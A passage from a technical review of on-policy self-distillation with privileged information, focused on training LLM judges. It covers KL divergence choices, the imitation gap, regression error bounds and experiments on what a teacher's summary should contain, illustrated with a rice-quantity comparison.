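| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 and 0.10 | 0.525 | 0.59 |
| 0.999 and 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

With two possible verdicts, the geometric mean averages the log-odds, so extreme probabilities carry more weight. In the bottom row, one overconfident judgement pulls the student to 0.91. A teacher that has read a decisive note often gives extreme probabilities, which is a good reason to use the forward KL for verdicts. Also, if the teacher's probabilities are accurate given the summary, their ordinary average is accurate given the case alone, while the geometric mean generally isn't.

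The choice between forward and reverse KL is less clear for a judge that gives marks. *DemoPSD* (2026) blends the teacher's and student's distributions geometrically to make a training target, because an arithmetic blend can merge two separate peaks into a diffuse target. But a geometric blend can also create a new peak. Suppose that with one summary the teacher gives probability 0.70 to a mark of 2, 0.20 to 3 and 0.04 to 4, and that with the other summary the probabilities of 2 and 4 are swapped. The forward KL, which leads the student to the arithmetic average, gives 0.37 to each of 2 and 4, and 0.20 to 3. The reverse KL, which leads to the geometric average, gives 0.29 to each of 2 and 4, and 0.35 to 3, so the student's most likely mark is one that was not the teacher's most likely mark with either summary.

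*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) points out that the two orders of the divergence push a student in almost the same direction when it is already close to the teacher on every input. The order matters when the student can't represent the teacher, which is often the case when the student doesn't see the summary.

### Limits of information and limits of ability

The two terms of the forward KL have different causes. The mutual information arises because the case doesn't contain what the teacher knows. The other term, KL(q̄ ‖ p), arises because the student may be unable to work out the teacher's average judgement q̄ even when the case determines it. Feng and colleagues prove that a less capable student still has the same target q̄ but ends up further from it.

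A student with unlimited reasoning could, in principle, derive from the problem everything in a worked solution that affects the verdict. A later outcome, such as whether a customer kept a recommended product, is evidence from outside the case, so the student can only learn how likely each outcome is given the case. An annotator's sentence can contain both outside evidence and material the student could derive.

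Research on mathematics often treats the two limits as one. Hossain and colleagues call the loss from an unseen worked solution irreducible, although the problem determines the answer. A student that can't derive the solution can't remove this loss, but the loss should shrink as the student improves. Their own experiment supports this. They cut off a model's attempts at points between 10% and 90% of their length, then let the same model continue with different kinds of help. The table shows how often it reached the right answer when continuing attempts that had originally failed.

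| Help given | 1.7-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 50% |
| Solution to an unrelated problem | 32% | 37% |
| Final answer only | 61% | 59% |
| Full reference solution | 77% | 67% |

Having the solution gave the smaller model an advantage of 40 percentage points and the larger model one of 17. The solutions were no less informative, so a lack of ability probably explains much of the smaller model's disadvantage without them. The comparison isn't exact, because the larger model failed on a different and probably harder set of problems, and it also succeeded less often when it had the solution. On attempts that had already succeeded, the solution added only 4 points for the smaller model and 2 for the larger.

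A larger model or more reasoning before the verdict can reduce the errors a judge makes because of limited ability. Neither can recover what an annotator happened to prefer or what a customer did later. The student can still learn the teacher's average judgement, which may be useful because a judge that outputs 0.86 is much better than one that guesses.

### The imitation gap

Robotics researchers met this problem before language-model researchers did. Robert and Qader describe a result by Weihs and colleagues, known as the imitation gap, which showed that when a teacher acts on information the student lacks, imitation averages over that information and can produce provably poor behaviour. Robert and Qader take from robotics the rule that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives at test time, and harmful if the student has to presuppose or memorise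 it.

Two examples show how a student can reconstruct information that only its teacher sees. In *Learning by Cheating*, one driving agent sees the exact layout of the scene, and a second agent with only a camera imitates it. The second agent succeeds because the camera image contains most of the same information. In RMA, a method for robots, the student learns to reconstruct the privileged information from its own recent history.

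Robert and Qader use the rule to rank forms of privileged information by risk, though they say the literature only partly supports the ranking. They rank a problem's final answer as the riskiest because they say the student can't reconstruct it, but whether it can depends on the student and the problem. Most language models can work out how much rice ten people need, but few can find the answer to a hard competition problem. A developer therefore can't apply the rule by looking at the summary alone, without considering what the particular student can do.

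Even when the student could work out the answer, the teacher may not show it how. Feng and colleagues prove this with an extreme case. The task is to write a string of T binary digits, with T at least 2, and a string succeeds only if all its digits are the same. The construction has four steps:

1. The untrained student chooses each digit by a fair coin toss, so it succeeds with probability 2^(1−T). For ten digits, that is about 0.2%.
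2. The teacher sees the student's complete string, including its last digit B, and gives B a probability of 1 at every position. When it writes a string of its own, it repeats B and always succeeds.
3. At each position in training, the student has seen only its own earlier digits, and these reveal nothing about B. Averaged over the two possible values of B, the teacher's target is 0.5 for each digit.
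4. The student already gives each digit 0.5, so training changes nothing.

The teacher always succeeds, but the student's success rate stays at 2^(1−T). The task is easy without privileged information, since a student could choose its first digit at random and then repeat it. The teacher relies on a digit the student hasn't written yet, so its targets never demonstrate this strategy.

This is most relevant to judges that write a rationale and learn from feedback on the whole rationale. A teacher that has read an annotator's verdict on the rice answers doesn't need to check the arithmetic, and might favour a rationale that skips that step. The student would then not learn to check the arithmetic, even though it could have done so from the prompt.

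Feng and colleagues also identify when a teacher's help survives the averaging. Each possible next token has a chance of success, which is the probability that the untrained student would succeed if it wrote that token and then continued in its own way. If the teacher, averaged over the possible summaries, shifts probability toward tokens with a higher chance of success, so does the student's target. A small enough step toward that target then improves the student's success, provided the gains outweigh any losses over all positions. For a judge that gives only a verdict, this means that the teacher's average judgement has to favour the verdict that is more likely to be right given the case.

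In one experiment on mathematics problems, a better teacher produced a worse student. The teacher saw the student's complete attempt and was trained with a penalty for departing from what the student would write. Removing the penalty raised the teacher's success rate from 73% to 79%, but lowered the student's average score on three competitions from 47.6 to 43.4. Each figure comes from a single training run.

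*Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) also reports that the teacher's improvement did not reliably predict the student's, across 16 kinds of privileged information, three agent benchmarks and three student models. Snell and colleagues found a closer link, but their explanations stayed the same throughout a task. With summaries specific to each case, the teacher's accuracy is a weaker guide to what the student will learn.

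### When a more informative feature gives a worse student

The averaging result assumes unlimited training data. With limited data, a summary can help in another way, by making the targets less noisy, and it can also hurt. Yang and colleagues analyse both effects in a linear model, in which a label y depends on ordinary features x, hidden features u and random noise:

y = x·w + u·v + ε.

The aim is to learn the weights w from n labelled cases and m unlabelled ones. There are d_x ordinary features, and the noise has variance σ². The teacher sees x and u, learns from the labelled cases and then predicts y for all of them. The student fits those predictions from x alone. Leaving out smaller terms, the expected squared errors in the student's weights are of the order

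ordinary regression: d_x (σ² + ‖v‖²) / n

distillation: d_x σ² / n + d_x ‖v‖² / (n + m).

Here u is independent of x, so the student can learn nothing about u from x. Distillation still helps, because the teacher accounts for the variation that u causes and the student can average out that variation over many more cases. Without unlabelled cases (m = 0), the student would end up with exactly the weights that ordinary regression gives, so there would be no benefit. For a judge, this suggests collecting comparisons that have an annotator's comments but no verdict. A language model also contains a lot of information before it is trained on any labels, so its judgements might reduce noise even without unlabelled cases, but the linear analysis doesn't cover this.

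More privileged features don't always help, because the teacher has to estimate a weight for each one. If it sees d_z of the hidden features, with combined squared weight ‖v_z‖², the error is approximately

d_x (σ² + ‖v‖² − ‖v_z‖²) / (n − d_x − d_z − 1) + d_x ‖v_z‖² / (n + m − d_x − 1).

Each added feature reduces the numerator of the first fraction but also its denominator. Yang and colleagues give an example with 10 ordinary features, 30 labelled cases, 200 unlabelled cases, σ = 15 and hidden weights of 10, 9, ..., 1. The formula gives an error of about 321 when the teacher sees no hidden features, 212 when it sees the six most important, and 268 when it sees all ten.

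Experiments on ranking showed a similar pattern. As a privileged feature became more predictive of the label, the student first improved and then got worse. The proposed explanation is that a highly predictive feature lets the teacher reproduce even the random noise in the labels. For a judge, that noise would include annotators' mistaken verdicts.

A test on Amazon's search logs shows that a student may recover little of a strong teacher's advantage. The models ranked products by likelihood of purchase, and the scores are relative to a model trained without distillation.

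| Privileged feature | Teacher | Student | Share of teacher's gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.028 | — |
| Product's position on the page | 1.182 | 1.078 | 43% |
| Whether the user clicked | 2.121 | 1.082 | 7% |
| Whether the user added it to the cart | 2.292 | 1.073 | 6% |

Of the three privileged features, adding a product to the cart predicts a purchase best, but it produced the weakest student. The students' scores are close and have no error bars, so their exact order is uncertain. The teachers differed much more, but this had almost no effect on the students. A student that learned from all three teachers together did best, at 1.112.

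### Judging without a reference answer

When the summary is a reference answer, the teacher only has to compare it with the candidate answer, but the student may have to solve the problem. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) model this situation in *Competence, Not Accuracy*. They assume that a judge without a reference works out its own answer, independently of the candidate, and approves the candidate if the two agree. Let r be the probability that the judge's own answer is right, and k the number of possible answers. If the judge's own answer is wrong, it is equally likely to be any of the k − 1 wrong answers.

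The judge then approves a correct candidate with probability r. It approves a wrong one only when it has made the same mistake, with probability (1 − r)/(k − 1). Chen and colleagues measure the judge by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, counting ties as half. Under these assumptions

AUC = ½ [ 1 + r − (1 − r)/(k − 1) ] = ½ + (rk − 1) / (2(k − 1)).

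A judge that always knows the answer has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. To do better than guessing, the judge must solve a fraction r of the problems that is greater than 1/k, where k is the number of answer options. With four options, that is more than a quarter. For free-text answers, k is effectively unlimited and the AUC is (1 + r)/2, so a student that solves 60% of the problems can reach at most 0.8, however good its teacher is. Under this model, distillation can raise that limit only by making the student better at solving the problems.

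The formula gives an upper limit if random scoring errors and mistakes that the judge shares with the candidate's author can only lower the AUC. Chen and colleagues tested it with two Claude models, Sonnet and Haiku, as judges. They measured judges directly, though not judges trained by distillation.

| Task | Judge | Problems solved unaided | Predicted limit on AUC | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
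| Research mathematics, five options | Sonnet | 26.7% | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Factual questions, free text | Sonnet | 56.7% | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Factual questions, free text | Haiku | 63.3% | 0.817 | 0.634 |
| Graduate science, four options | Sonnet | 62.6% | 0.751 | 0.735 |
| Graduate science, four options | Haiku | 54.0% | 0.694 | 0.794 |

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for why the last row exceeds the limit. The first is that the science figures pool answers to different questions, so a judge can score well just by telling easy questions from hard ones. The second is that Haiku may have solved more problems when it had a candidate's reasoning to read. This possibility makes the limit harder to test, because a judge's accuracy when solving problems unaided may understate what it can do while grading.

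Solving more than 1/k of the problems doesn't guarantee useful verdicts. Two small open models solved 37% and 42% of the four-option science questions, well above the 25% needed, but were no better than chance at judging, with AUCs of 0.48 and 0.47.

Chen and colleagues limit their model to questions with a single correct answer, judged without a rubric or outside evidence. They note that checking an answer can be easier than solving the problem when a judge can test units, a boundary condition or one step of a proof. The model also doesn't cover comparisons that depend on tone or on how much an annotator values a clear explanation, because these have no single answer for the judge to work out.

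## What the teacher's summary should contain

Developers can choose what to put in the teacher's prompt, though they can't change how much a case reveals about the teacher's judgement. They can present the same annotator's opinion as a bare verdict, a criterion or a long critique. Five studies from 2026 compare kinds of privileged information, but none trains a judge. Their students solve problems, write answers or act as agents, so applying the findings to judges is an extrapolation.

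### The main choices

The summary can be a comment an annotator has already written, or a language model can write it from a correct answer, a worked solution or a record of what happened. A model can produce thousands of summaries in a uniform style, but it may misread its source material or reveal an answer it was told to leave out.

If the summary states the verdict, the teacher can repeat it without comparing the answers. A teacher whose summary omits the verdict has to judge the answers itself. It may then get the case wrong, but it can also disagree with a mistaken label.

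A summary can be short and general, such as "this comparison depends on correctness", or long and specific, working through both answers line by line. A detailed summary helps a weak teacher more, but less of it applies to other comparisons.

**The summary can describe either the case or the student's own rationale.** Developers can write a summary of the case once and reuse it in every training run. A summary of the rationale can point to the sentence where the reasoning went wrong, but someone has to write a new one for each attempt, and the student has to write a rationale in the first place.

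### Three summaries for the rice comparison

In the rice example, answer A gives the right total of 750 grams with no explanation, and answer B explains the method well but arrives at 700. Three possible summaries are:

- Verdict only: "A is better."
- Decisive criterion: "The user is going to cook this, so a correct total matters more than a clear explanation."
- Full critique: "Ten people need 300 ÷ 4 × 10 = 750 grams. A gives this total but no method. B finds the amount per person and multiplies by ten, which is the right method, but it gets 700. A cook who follows B will make too little rice, so A is better."

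If the summary contains only the verdict, the student learns about as much as it would from the label. If the student also writes a rationale, the teacher will assign higher probability to any words that lead towards A, whether or not they concern the arithmetic.

If the summary states only the decisive criterion, the teacher learns the annotator's preference but has to do the arithmetic itself. If it does the sum correctly, it will favour A, and its targets will cover both the calculation and the priority, which the student can reproduce on a new case. But the teacher may make the same arithmetic mistake as B and pass on a wrong verdict.

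The full critique removes that risk and shows the student how to check the total. But it leaves the teacher little to judge, so the teacher's probabilities will be extreme even when the annotator found the choice difficult. If the student writes rationales, the teacher will also tend to favour those worded like the critique over others that are just as good.

### Gaps in ability and gaps in information

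A teacher with a summary may do better than its student because it is more capable or because the summary gives it information the student lacks. In *DOPD*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term "privilege illusion" for mistaking an advantage in information for one in ability. They argue that distillation can close a gap in ability, but that a student can only mimic an advantage that comes from information it doesn't have.

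To separate the two, they show the privileged information to both models during training and compare the probabilities that the models give to each token of the student's text. With s for the summary, the gap at token n is

A_n = | log p_T(y_n | x, s, y_<n) − log p_S(y_n | x, s, y_<n) |.

Since both models have the same information here, any remaining difference should reflect ability. Suppose a rationale on the rice answers calls B's total "wrong", and the teacher, after reading the annotator's sentence, gives that word a probability of 0.95. If the student would give it 0.90 after reading the same sentence, the gap in log probability is only 0.05. If the student would give it 0.50, the gap is 0.64, which suggests that the student can't make full use of the sentence.

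Yu and colleagues tested the measure with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student. When they dropped the 20% of tokens with the largest gaps from the loss, the student made only about half its usual gain after 100 steps. Dropping a random 20%, or the 20% with the smallest gaps, made almost no difference. Their training method, DOPD, therefore pulls the student hardest towards the teacher at tokens where the gap is large and the teacher is more confident than the student. At other tokens it uses a weaker pull, sometimes towards a copy of the student that sees the summary.

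The measure has two drawbacks for a judge. In self-distillation, the teacher and student start with the same weights, so the gap begins at zero for every token. A small gap also doesn't prove that the student couldn't have found the information on its own. If both models are told that B's total is wrong, their predictions about it will agree even if the student could have found the error by checking the sum.

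### Whether to give the answer

Yu and colleagues also varied what the summary contained. GPT-5.4 wrote step-by-step hints from each question and its correct answer. It was instructed to leave out the final answer and any calculated results, keep each hint concise and not too specific to the case, and number the hints. For factoring 5x² + 90x − 1040, the hints were to look for a common factor, choose a factoring strategy, find the pair of numbers that splits the middle term, and expect two linear factors.

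The table shows the scores on two general tests for students trained with five versions of the summary. The untrained student scored 60.4 on C-Eval and 35.4 on LiveBench.

| What the summary contained | C-Eval | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 59.5 | 36.7 |
| Nothing | 63.0 | 39.4 |
| Steps with the calculations carried out | 63.1 | 38.9 |
| Hints condensed to a short summary | 65.8 | 43.6 |
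| Steps without the calculations | 71.3 | 49.8 |

Giving the teacher only the answer worked worse than giving it no summary, and on C-Eval it left the student slightly worse than before training. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the student fitting answers it cannot derive. Adding the calculations to the hints removed almost all of the hints' benefit.

These differences are large, but they may come partly from DOPD itself, which needs privileged information to determine how to treat each token. Without any, it did worse than ordinary on-policy distillation, which scored 65.2 and 40.9. Bare answers also did no harm when Yu and colleagues trained models on questions about images. Scores on two tests were 64.6 and 63.2 with the answer alone, and 63.2 and 60.0 with no summary. The best summary gave the positions and names of the relevant objects, and scores with it were 67.4 and 67.2.

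A larger study of mathematics problems, *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found much less harm from showing the teacher only the final answer. It trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on about 29,000 problems, using on-policy self-distillation with a frozen teacher. It compared the full solution and the final answer with three short descriptions that a larger model wrote from the solution. The first names a strategy, such as a theorem or tool, without applying it. The second frames the problem without specifying a method. The third and shortest gives only the area of mathematics and the type of object involved.

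The scores below are average percentages on three competitions, using the best of eight checkpoints for each competition.

| Summary | Average length in tokens | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | — | 35.9 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| Full solution | 657 | 43.9 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| Strategy | 39 | 40.8 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| Framing | 25 | 42.8 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| Category | 18 | 43.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
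| Final answer | — | 42.1 | 63.6 | 66.8 |

At the two larger model sizes, training with only the final answer worked as well as training with the full solution. At 1.7 billion parameters, the size of Yu and colleagues' student, training with only the final answer still raised the score by about six points. The two studies differ in their teachers, training methods and tests, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict.

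### How specific the summary should be

In Tian and colleagues' experiments, short, abstract summaries worked better for the larger models, but only by one or two points. They repeated the comparison of the full solution with the two short summaries, the framing and the category, using three random seeds. Averaged over all checkpoints, both short summaries beat the full solution with every seed at 4 and 8 billion parameters, by between 0.5 and 1.0 points on average. At 1.7 billion parameters, the full solution did slightly better on average. Tian and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that a small model may need the worked steps because it can't reconstruct them from a hint.

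The best level of detail also changed with the task. On four other tests of mathematics, science and logic, three different kinds of summary each came first at least once at every model size. Mixing several kinds in one training run didn't reliably help.

In one run with the 4B model, Tian and colleagues gave the teacher the first 10% of the solution plus the final answer. The student scored 63.9, slightly more than with the full solution but less than with any of the three short descriptions, which abstract from the solution instead of cutting it off. This suggests that a developer who wants shorter summaries for training a judge should have the annotator's comments rewritten instead of keeping only their opening lines.

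The most puzzling result is that the category summary did about as well as a complete solution, even though it only names the kind of problem, in about 18 tokens, and most students could probably recognise that for themselves. Part of the improvement may therefore have nothing to do with the summary's content. A control with an unrelated reference could test this.

### A rubric or one good answer

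Requests for advice have many good answers, unlike most mathematics problems, which have a single right one. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (Bablani, Gupta and Chen, 2026) compares two teachers for training models to answer such requests. One teacher saw a reference answer. The other saw a rubric for that request, given as a list of things the response should do and a list of things it should not do. The researchers left the rubric's numerical weights out of the teacher's prompt.

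They first measured how strongly each summary ties the teacher to one wording. For each of 423 health questions, they took the reference answer and had GPT-4.1 write about eight other good answers. They calculated the teacher's average negative log-probability per token for each answer, where a lower figure means the answer is more likely under the teacher.

| Teacher's summary | Reference answer | Other good answers |
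|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 2.32 | 1.62 |
| Reference answer | 0.38 | 1.56 |

With the rubric in its prompt, the teacher assigns the reference answer a log-probability 0.70 per token lower than that of the other answers. With the reference in its prompt instead, it assigns that answer a log-probability 1.18 per token higher than that of the others. The difference is 1.88, so replacing the rubric with the reference makes that one answer about 6.5 times (exp(1.88)) as likely per token, relative to the others. On science questions, the factor was 2.3.

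The teacher gives good answers other than the reference about the same probability whether it sees the rubric or the reference. Seeing the reference mainly makes the teacher more likely to copy it, which helps little when the student writes something different. On the student's own text, the KL divergence between teacher and student was 0.37 per token with the rubric and 0.21 with the reference. Bablani and colleagues conclude that the rubric gives the stronger training signal.

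The rubric also produced better students. The next table shows models trained by full fine-tuning with the forward KL. The scores measure how well their answers met a rubric, with a maximum of 1. In the reinforcement learning column, the rubric was the reward, not a summary.

| Model and test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Reference answer | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, health | 0.169 | 0.193 | 0.165 | 0.212 |
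| Qwen2.5 14B, health | 0.269 | 0.268 | 0.267 | 0.347 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, health | 0.141 | 0.116 | 0.104 | 0.196 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, science | 0.574 | 0.576 | 0.642 | 0.666 |

Both tests grade answers against rubrics, so the comparison favors a teacher that reads rubrics. Bablani and colleagues note that the ordering might not hold if the rubrics were poor or included criteria that earned no credit on the test. They also trained each configuration only once.

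The advantage of rubrics disappeared when the 7B student learned from text the teacher had written. It then scored 0.154 with rubrics and 0.156 with references on the health test, both below its score before training. This advantage might therefore not carry over to a judge that outputs only a verdict.

A writer's teacher can copy a reference answer, but a judge's teacher compares it with the candidates. The closest equivalent for a judge is a reference rationale, such as the full critique of the rice answers. If the student writes rationales, these results are a reason to prefer the decisive criterion to a full rationale, because many differently worded rationales could satisfy it.

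KL, which Bablani and colleagues use to measure a summary's strength, didn't reliably predict the best student in Tian and colleagues' experiments. The full solution moved the teacher furthest from the student at every model size, but it didn't produce the best student at 4 or 8 billion parameters. A large divergence may reflect useful corrections, but it may also come from differences in phrasing.

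### Feedback that follows the student's own steps

*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) tested whether a summary should follow what the student wrote. The student, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, solved mathematics problems in numbered steps. In one condition, the teacher saw a reference solution. In the other, a 32-billion-parameter model read the reference solution and the student's attempt, then wrote a step-by-step critique. The teacher saw only the problem and this critique. The model writing the critique had to copy the student's correct steps word for word and rewrite mistaken or incomplete ones while staying as close as possible to the student's approach.

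They trained on 282 problems and tested on 30, with twelve attempts at each problem.

| Training | Average correct | Majority answer correct | Correct at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 19.7% | 8 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Reference solution | 30.6% | 13 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Step-by-step critique | 35.8% | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

The critique did best on every measure. But the test set is very small, and Kara and Ersoy also used it to choose the best checkpoint for each measure, so the true differences could be considerably smaller.

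Their analysis of individual tokens offers an explanation. They calculated how much each summary changed the log-probability of each word the student had written. When an attempt was entirely correct, the critique made its words more likely, while the reference solution made nearly all of them less likely because it used different phrasing and notation. When an attempt contained one mistake, the critique made the words at the mistake less likely and the correct steps before it more likely, while the reference solution made words throughout the attempt less likely. Kara and Ersoy illustrate these patterns with sample attempts but don't report how often each occurred.

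How much of the student's attempt the critique repeats also matters. When the critique marked a step as correct without copying it, the teacher drifted from the student's wording and correct text became less likely. The version that worked copied the attempt up to the first mistake, replaced the mistaken step and continued from there. Kara and Ersoy suggest that this works because language models tend to continue text by copying matching passages from their prompts.

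Suppose the student judge writes this rationale about the rice answers: "B shows every step. Its total of 700 grams is right. B is better." A summary in this style would be: "B shows every step. Its total should be 750 grams, so 700 is wrong. A is better, because the cook needs the right amount." The teacher would give high scores to the student's first sentence and low scores from the point where the student accepted B's total. The original annotator's sentence contains the same correction, but a teacher given that sentence might also give low scores to the student's harmless remark about B's steps.

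The accompanying blog post, Gensyn's *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, says this is the most expensive of the three methods because it needs a capable critic, whereas developers can reuse reference solutions across training runs. It also describes an attempt that took the wrong approach from the start, so the critic could only supply its own complete solution, and the training signal looked much like the one from a reference solution. A judge whose rationale begins with the wrong criterion might cause the same problem.

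### Diagnosing a whole run

Some cases are too long to include in a summary in full. An agent may take dozens of actions before it succeeds or fails, and most of them have no effect on the result. In *What and When to Distill*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained agents with the SERL method and tested several kinds of privileged information. In one version, a separate language model read the whole run and wrote a short diagnosis for the teacher, identifying the mistake that caused a failure or the behaviour that helped. It could also read a successful run at the same task for comparison.

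In SERL, the reward alone decides whether an action should become more or less likely, and the teacher mainly adjusts the size of the change. The weight on each token of an action is

w = clip( exp( sgn(A) · (log π_T − log π_S) ), w_min, w_max ),

where A is positive for runs that did better than average and negative for the rest, and "clip" keeps the weight between two limits. If a run failed and the diagnosis halves the probability of a word in one of its actions, the penalty on that word doubles before clipping. A small additional loss trains the student to imitate the teacher directly, but only on the words of its actions.

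Both the teacher and the student were based on a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| What the teacher saw | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher (GRPO only) | 75.3 | 64.1 |
| The environment's response to each action | 90.0 | 80.1 |
| The rest of the run after each action | 83.1 | 76.6 |
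| Response to each action and a successful run | 90.4 | 81.3 |
| Those two and the rest of the run | 76.1 | 77.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6's diagnosis of the run | 86.7 | 78.1 |
| The same, written with a successful run for comparison | 89.4 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B's diagnosis of the run | 76.4 | 69.2 |
| The same, written with a successful run for comparison | 76.7 | 68.8 |

The best diagnoses worked about as well as the best unedited feedback. Showing the teacher everything worked much worse, which Li and colleagues attribute to later events with no clear connection to the action in question. The table has no row in which the teacher reads the same complete run unedited, so it doesn't show how much summarising contributed.

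Switching the summary writer from Kimi-K2.6 to the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B lowered the score on each test by 9 to 13 percentage points. Li and colleagues think the main reason for the drop on WebShop is that Qwen could read only 32,000 tokens at a time, compared with 256,000 for Kimi, and so missed parts of the longer runs. They didn't test this explanation separately.

Using a weaker model to write the summaries did less harm in Tian and colleagues' study, where the writer already had the solution and only had to describe it. Short summaries still worked better than full solutions for the two larger students when the writer had 8 billion parameters instead of 397 billion. But in an audit of 1,200 problems, 4.2% of the smaller writer's strategy hints contained something equivalent to the answer, compared with 1.4% of the larger writer's. Developers who tell a model to leave the verdict out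 of a judge's summaries should therefore check that it has done so.

### Which rules might carry over to judges

The most consistent finding is that the fullest summary seldom produces the best student. Shorter or more targeted information produced better students than worked calculations, reference answers or complete records of later events, except with the smallest model in Tian and colleagues' study. None of these comparisons measured the accuracy of verdicts. A small judge might well need the full critique of the rice answers to be a useful teacher.

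Three of the studies support a summary that indicates what to look for and leaves the teacher to apply it. Yu and colleagues' hints without calculations, the rubrics, and the strategy and framing summaries at the larger model sizes are all of this kind. For a judge, the closest equivalent is naming the decisive criterion. But when one answer is correct and the other is wrong, stating that correctness matters most almost reveals the verdict, a weakness that hints in mathematics usually don't have.

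Feedback tied to a particular step or action did well in both studies that tested it. To use it with a judge, the judge has to write a rationale, and Kara and Ersoy's version also needs a capable critic throughout training.

Evidence is mixed on whether a summary used to train solvers should state the answer, but the case for leaving the verdict out of a judge's summary is stronger. A mathematics teacher that knows the final answer still has to assess a whole derivation, so its targets can contain more than the answer. But a judge may output only the verdict, which the training data usually already include as a label.

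## A judge trained on annotators' reasons

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the method directly on judges in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*. They used one Qwen3 model as both teacher and student, and showed the teacher a human annotator's reason for preferring one of the answers.

Hong and colleagues' judge reads a prompt and two answers, names the qualities that matter most for the task, compares the answers on each, and ends with "A" or "B". The teacher's prompt is the same except that the annotator's reason follows the two answers. They trained models with 4 and 30 billion parameters and compared them with the same models trained by reinforcement learning on the verdict alone.

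### The annotators' reasons

The reasons come from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of human preferences collected from more than 6,400 annotators. At least three annotators compared each pair of answers, and each justified their choice in 10 to 50 words. Judging by keywords, about half of the justifications concern correctness, about half clarity and coherence, and just under a third length.

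The guidelines told annotators to begin with a sentence stating which response was better, and whether it was slightly or much better, so a reason normally reveals the label. Hong and colleagues don't mention removing that sentence. They probably left it in, because their reasons average about 270 characters, longer than the dataset's averages for the subjects they used.

They did remove ties, the multilingual part of the dataset and many duplicates. About 35% of the remaining rows were exact copies of others, and 918 of some 1,550 validation examples also appeared in the training data, so any judge trained on this dataset may have inflated accuracy on the original validation set. Hong and colleagues measured accuracy on two other benchmarks.

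### What a reward for the verdict leaves out

The reinforcement learning baseline is Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO. The judge writes eight rationales for each comparison and earns a reward of 1 for each that ends in the annotators' choice. Every token in a rationale gets the same credit, which is the rationale's reward minus the average reward of the eight. Suppose five of the eight rationales for the rice comparison end in A, the right verdict. Each token in those five gets a credit of 0.375, and each token in the other three gets −0.625. If the judge chose A in one of the five only because it was shorter, training reinforces that reasoning too.

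Judges are especially likely to be right for a bad reason, because there are only two possible verdicts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that models almost never reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning on mathematics problems, but often gave the right verdict with a flawed critique on comparisons from HelpSteer3.

Training a judge only on verdicts can make its reasons less like human ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, broke human reasons into separate points and measured what share of them a judge's reasons matched. Verdict-only training lowered that share from 25% to 21%. The proportion of the judge's points that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%.

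In Hong and colleagues' self-distillation, the student writes four rationales for each comparison, and the loss is the reverse KL between student and teacher at every token. The loss contains no reward, and the label affects it only through the annotator's reason. If the student writes that clarity matters most for the rice question, the teacher can give "accuracy" a higher probability than "clarity" at that word, whatever the rationale's verdict. Self-distillation also provides a training signal when all four rationales reach the same verdict, whereas Dr. GRPO gives every token zero credit in that case.

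### Sharpening and spreading

The reason affects some words far more than others. Hong and colleagues measure one aspect of this with the entropy shift,

ΔH_t = H( π(· | s_t) ) − H( π(· | s_t, z) ),

where s_t is the prompt, the answers and the rationale up to token t, z is the annotator's reason, and H is the entropy of the distribution over the next token. A positive shift means that the reason makes the model more certain of the next token, which they call context sharpening. A negative shift means that the reason makes it less certain, which they call context spreading.

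Here are invented probabilities for the first criterion in a rationale about the rice answers, with entropies in natural logarithms:

| | "Clarity" | "Correctness" | "Accuracy" | Entropy | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening: student | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.08 | |
| Sharpening: teacher | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.15 | +0.93 |
| Spreading: student | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.52 | |
| Spreading: teacher | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 1.05 | −0.53 |

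In both cases the teacher gives less probability to the word "clarity", as the annotator's reason implies it should. It concentrates its probability on one word with sharpening and divides it among several with spreading.

One real example of sharpening concerns two explanations of some TypeScript code. The annotator had written that the better answer "correctly includes" something. Where the rationale names a criterion, the student split its probability among several, but the teacher gave "Correctness" a probability of 0.97. In an example of spreading, from a story-writing task, the student gave "Originality" a probability of 0.83. The annotator had stressed "factually verifiable" details, and the teacher spread its probability over alternatives that included "Correctness", "Error" and "Fidelity".

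Hong and colleagues interpret sharpening as teaching the student to memorise one expression for a criterion, and spreading as teaching it the underlying idea, because several expressions remain possible. They base this on the probabilities and did not measure it in the student.

### Where the loss falls

To find out which words carry the training signal, Hong and colleagues took 102 rationales, totaling about 104,000 tokens, that the untrained 30-billion-parameter model had written. They had GPT-5.5 mark the passages that name and define criteria.

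| Part of the rationale | Share of tokens | Share of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that name and define criteria | 16.7% | 44.4% |
| The main noun of each criterion, within those passages | 0.4% | 11.1% |

The average token in these passages has about four times the loss of a token elsewhere, so the effect of the annotators' reasons is concentrated on the choice of criteria. However, more than half of the total loss still comes from the rest of the rationale.

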